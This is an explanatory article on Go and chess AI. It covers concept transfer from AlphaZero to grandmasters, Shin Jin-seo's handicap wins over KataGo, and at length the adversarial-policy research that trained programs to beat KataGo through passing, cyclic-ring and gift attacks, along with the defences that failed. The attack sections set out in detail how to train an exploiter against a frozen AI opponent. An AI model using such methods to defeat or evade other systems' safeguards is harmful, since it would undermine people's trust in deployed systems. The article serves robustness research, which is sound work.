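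Game results are a useful check because they don't depend on a program to grade the moves. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Choi and colleagues estimate that better opening moves account for about a fifth of the effect. Younger players might have won more often anyway as they matured. Games between humans also always produce as many losses as wins, so their results can't show whether the whole profession has become stronger.

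Later researchers have mostly accepted that play improved. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a study of openings up to 2024 with 31,559 human games from the AI era, cites Shin and colleagues' result and describes both amateurs and professionals as noticeably better, but it didn't grade the moves again. The main replication is still the agreement between the two teams, which both judged moves with programs from the same family.

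### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals have to work out for themselves why a program rates a move highly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from DeepMind's chess program and teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so that a position can have more or less of it. To find one, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position and a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* for which

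v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's list of numbers for the position reached in the preferred line and *z*⁻ is the list for the matching position in the worse one. Many directions satisfy this, so they chose one that used as few of the numbers as possible. The result is a quantity that stays higher when AlphaZero's plan goes ahead. It comes without a name or an explanation, and a person can only infer its meaning from the positions that have most of it.

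Many such directions are useless to a human, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the right moves in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They discarded the concept if the weaker version didn't learn to choose the stronger version's moves. To test whether a concept was new, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games. They kept the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. Some grandmaster may still know a concept that passes this test, since it measures only how well the concept fits recorded human play.

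The grandmasters first solved a set of positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new positions that showed the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first. They saw no verbal description of the concepts, so anything they learned came from the examples.

The researchers describe no control group, which matters a good deal with only four players and a small number of positions. The last set may have been easier, or the players may have realised that these puzzles tended to have strange answers and begun to look for strange moves. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions between the two tests would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts. The correct answers were AlphaZero's own moves, so the experiment has the same problem as the Go research of judging human play by an AI's choices. Nobody measured whether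 the grandmasters later played better in tournaments. The experiment does add a test on new positions, where remembering a particular solution would not help.

*Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on making AlphaZero's play more creative, cites González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta's "AlphaZero Ideas" (2022) as evidence that the program changed the style of professional chess players. This change does not necessarily mean that they make better moves.

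### Two stones against KataGo

Professionals play better openings now, but they are still weaker than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating below 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and cites DeepMind's figure of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Taken literally, that gap means a human would win about one game in 1,600. But programs earn such ratings by playing other programs. Handicap games show how big a head start a human would need, which the ratings don't.

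In July 2026 the top-ranked Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two handicap stones. He lost the first game badly. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (Cheon, 2026) reports that he won the second by 4.5 points after about 4 hours and 50 minutes, the first official win over KataGo by any professional. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (Kwon, 2026) reports that he won the third two days later by 11.5 points in 221 moves.

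The conditions also helped him in other ways. Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated brief, reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. More time or newer hardware would have let it examine more positions and play better.

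The Chinese newspaper estimated that the two stones gave Shin a lead of about 17 points at the start, and he planned to protect it. In the second game he chose the flying knife to use up space early and leave the program less room to catch up. He said afterwards that the opening had gone as planned, but that at one point in the middle of the game he thought he was losing. According to DoNews, his winning chances never fell below 89%, so if that figure is right, his position was much better than he thought.

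His fear is understandable. The Yangcheng Evening News explains that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent assumes the program has already worked out the follow-up. So strong players who begin with a lead tend to avoid fights. Shin does not appear to have used the cyclic attack, a trick that exploits a weakness in how Go programs judge ring-shaped groups.

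If the head start was worth 17 points, KataGo won back about 12 in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third. Shin may have given up some of those points on purpose, since players who are ahead often choose safer moves that gain fewer points. Without the two stones, he would very probably have lost both games. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap, which makes the result sound like a reversal of Lee's 4–1 defeat. Lee and Ke had played AlphaGo without a handicap.

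The match still suggests that the gap is smaller than the ratings imply. A program that is reliably a few points better can win almost every even game, so a score like AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 doesn't show how much better it was. Before AI, Go players said that a top professional would need three stones against God. Shin beat KataGo with two, though the match was only three games long and played at 20 seconds a move.

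## What do the attacks on KataGo show about what it understands?

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone head start. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, had already beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine had learned the method from a program that Pelrine's own team of AI researchers had trained to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built the program.

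### Training a program to beat KataGo

Their program is an adversarial policy, trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run any position through KataGo's network and use the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

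AlphaGo predicted its opponent's moves with its own policy network, but the attacker has to predict KataGo's moves in particular. So whenever the attacker's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it drew a move from KataGo's policy network. This underestimates KataGo because it leaves out KataGo's own search. Wang and colleagues also tried running a full KataGo search at each of these positions, which is more accurate but takes far more computation. The simpler method was good enough for most of their results.

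The attacker's network was small and started random, so at first it would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo and learned little. The researchers therefore first trained it against early, weak versions from KataGo's published training history. They moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning often enough, and at the end raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits a move.

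Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the figure at 10%, because they estimate that KataGo's training took more computation. An earlier version of the attacker needed 8% and won 94 games out of 100, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023).

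### The passing attack

The team's first attacker won in a way that many Go players thought didn't count. It took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead on points. After KataGo's last move, one move before the game ended, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and its average winning margin at 134 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

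Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and by that method KataGo would have won easily. These games used Tromp-Taylor rules, which were written for computers and treat every stone on the board as alive. KataGo therefore got no points for areas that contained stray enemy stones. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, and that they had told it to use them. They had also switched off the optional settings that make it pass early in games with people.

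That reply is right, and KataGo did make a mistake under its own rules. But the mistake is weak evidence of how well KataGo understands Go, and was easy to fix. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but only 8% when KataGo used 16 visits, even when the attacker had the more accurate model of its opponent. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

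### The cyclic attack, step by step

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a quite different attacker. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. Wang and colleagues go through one game in detail, with the attacker playing White and KataGo using 1,600 visits:

1. White opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20, White starts a small square cluster of stones in one quarter of the board. It looks dead. Elsewhere White plays mostly near the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo.
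3. KataGo surrounds the cluster, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
4. From move 74, White slowly surrounds the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo often plays elsewhere.
5. At move 189, White closes the last way out. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that, by the team's account, even someone who had played for a few months might find. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way back.

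The ring and the cluster inside it are racing to capture each other, and the outcome depends on their liberties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black's ring has five liberties, White's cluster has three, and they share none. White fills one of the ring's liberties, and Black can still safely play elsewhere. White fills another, which leaves three each with Black to move. If Black now attacks the cluster, Black captures it one move before White would capture the ring. If Black plays elsewhere again, White reduces the ring to two liberties and wins the race. A program that counted the ring's three liberties twice would get six and wrongly judge that Black still had time to play elsewhere.

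KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring. AlphaGo's estimate also stayed too high after Lee's move 78, but only for several moves.

The attacker, using 600 visits per move, won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo needs only about 128 visits to be stronger than any human. When KataGo used one million visits, the attacker won 82% of 50 games, and when it used ten million, the attacker won 72% of 50. These last two figures could easily be off by ten percentage points. Few people could use ten million visits, though, because they take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

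More search helps KataGo. The team took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But the attacker trained against deeper search set longer traps. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

### Who can beat whom

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats every professional in an even game, but it is a terrible Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

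Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Against the strongest bot available on KGS, a version of KataGo unconnected to the team, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, and also won after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. The result is much more interesting than a memorised sequence of moves or a meaningless pattern that happens to defeat one network, because a person can understand the weakness and use it in new positions.

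Other people have beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. The attacking program did less well against opponents it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's moves in those games, which probably lowered its win rate. David Wu, KataGo's author, tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly.

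### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. He picked them by hand, including near-identical groups with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions. By May 2023 the original attacker had lost all 400 of its test games against the new KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

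Wu kept adding positions, and Tseng and colleagues kept training attackers. Against the December 2023 network they found a new ring attack and a "gift attack", which needs no ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones where it must then recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell quickly with more search. After Wu added positions from both attacks, the gift attack stopped winning and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker further, using less than 1% of the computation that had gone into KataGo by then. It learned to make a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games.

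Their next defence automated this contest. Over nine rounds, they trained a copy of KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved copy. The copy played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat every attacker it had met, though its ordinary play became somewhat weaker, but the ninth attacker still beat the final version. A separate attacker that had never seen the earlier rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had helped. Attackers took 18 times as much computation as defences, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

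Tseng and colleagues also tried a different kind of network. KataGo's is convolutional, so in each layer a point mostly receives information from its neighbours. In a vision transformer, distant parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer might not have it. They trained one that played at about the level of top professionals, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

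| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo copy after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The transformer had far less training than KataGo, so its result is weaker evidence of how a mature transformer program would do. The May 2024 network is the newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested. The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, and these win rates don't apply to them.

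### Did KataGo ever learn what a group is?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Wang's co-authors, thinks the program never learned the general concept of a group. Someone who knows that a group without liberties comes off the board can apply the rule to a ring without ever having seen one. Tseng and colleagues make a similar point, writing that top Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs learn easily. They say an amateur could defend against their ring attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring first. KataGo got this wrong even after training on more than 50 million games.

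If KataGo has only a collection of partial rules, learning to handle one sort of ring shouldn't help much with the next. The results of the defences roughly fit this, since KataGo needed new examples for each successive ring attack. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, because to a person they are the same trick.

But KataGo judges nearly all groups better than any human. If it had no idea of a group, it ought to go wrong in many ordinary fights, and it doesn't.

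### A good method with a hole in it

Wu thinks that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works for almost every shape except a large ring. He compares a convolutional network to "a game of telephone", because information crosses the board only by passing from neighbour to neighbour. A stone that receives a count of three liberties from the east and has one of its own passes a count of four to the west. This gives the right total for a line of stones or a branching shape, but in a ring the count comes back to where it started and the network counts the same liberties again.

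To avoid counting the same stones more than once, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already counted. A commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that programmers also find it easier to write code that skips this step. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger turn up in fewer than one game in 1,000, so a harder method would rarely have helped the network in self-play. In early 2023 he was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

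*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post, questions whether Wu's explanation is complete, because KataGo solves simpler problems that also involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that this supports his explanation. KataGo goes wrong when there is a large ring, and its judgement recovers if someone edits the position to break the ring, even when the stones inside remain surrounded.

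Wang and colleagues found similar evidence inside the network. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, with a stone or two changed so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score or the best moves, but it dramatically changed KataGo's evaluation. In the network's 26th layer, two or three of the 256 channels, each of which covers the whole board, responded very differently to the two positions. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the old KataGo with one trained on rings. When the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone, those channels showed nothing unusual.

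This is good evidence of a specific fault, but it doesn't show that the fault is double counting. Wang and colleagues warn that the fault may start in an earlier layer. They also mention that ordinary code gives KataGo's network liberty counts as part of its input. So the network may be misjudging how many liberties a ring could gain, or how long the ring would survive a fight, rather than miscounting the liberties it has now.

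Training should correct a single fault of this kind, and it partly did, since KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training examples. The transformer result is evidence against the idea that the weakness requires convolution, although Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not share it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore such positions. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the copy that went through nine rounds faced a ring-building attacker in 18% of its training games and still lost to a new kind of ring.

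Wu's explanation and Russell's view are more compatible than they sound. Wu describes how a program could learn to judge groups superbly without learning a rule that covers all of them. Whether such a program has the concept of a group depends partly on how one defines "concept". The failed defences suggest that the problem goes beyond one faulty count, because the network didn't learn a general rule about rings from many examples of them.

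### Do people have blind spots like this?

It may be unfair to expect any mind to have no such weaknesses. In the LessWrong discussion where Wu described his tests on other programs, someone imagined training an attacker on millions of queries to a simulated Magnus Carlsen. Another participant expected this to find flaws in Carlsen's chess, but only ones that a player would have to be a top grandmaster to exploit. Go professionals had a blind spot about early 3-3 invasions, but it only made their openings slightly worse and didn't let beginners beat them.

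If people are equally vulnerable, a weak player with enough access to a frozen copy of a champion should be able to find a trick that wins repeatedly. Nobody can test this on a person. The original experiment was unfair in one way, because KataGo couldn't learn between games, whereas a professional who lost a huge ring of stones to a beginner would be more careful the next time.

A human player would probably learn to counter the attack after seeing it once. KataGo still lost to rings of a slightly different shape, even though the later defences had given it thousands of games to learn from.
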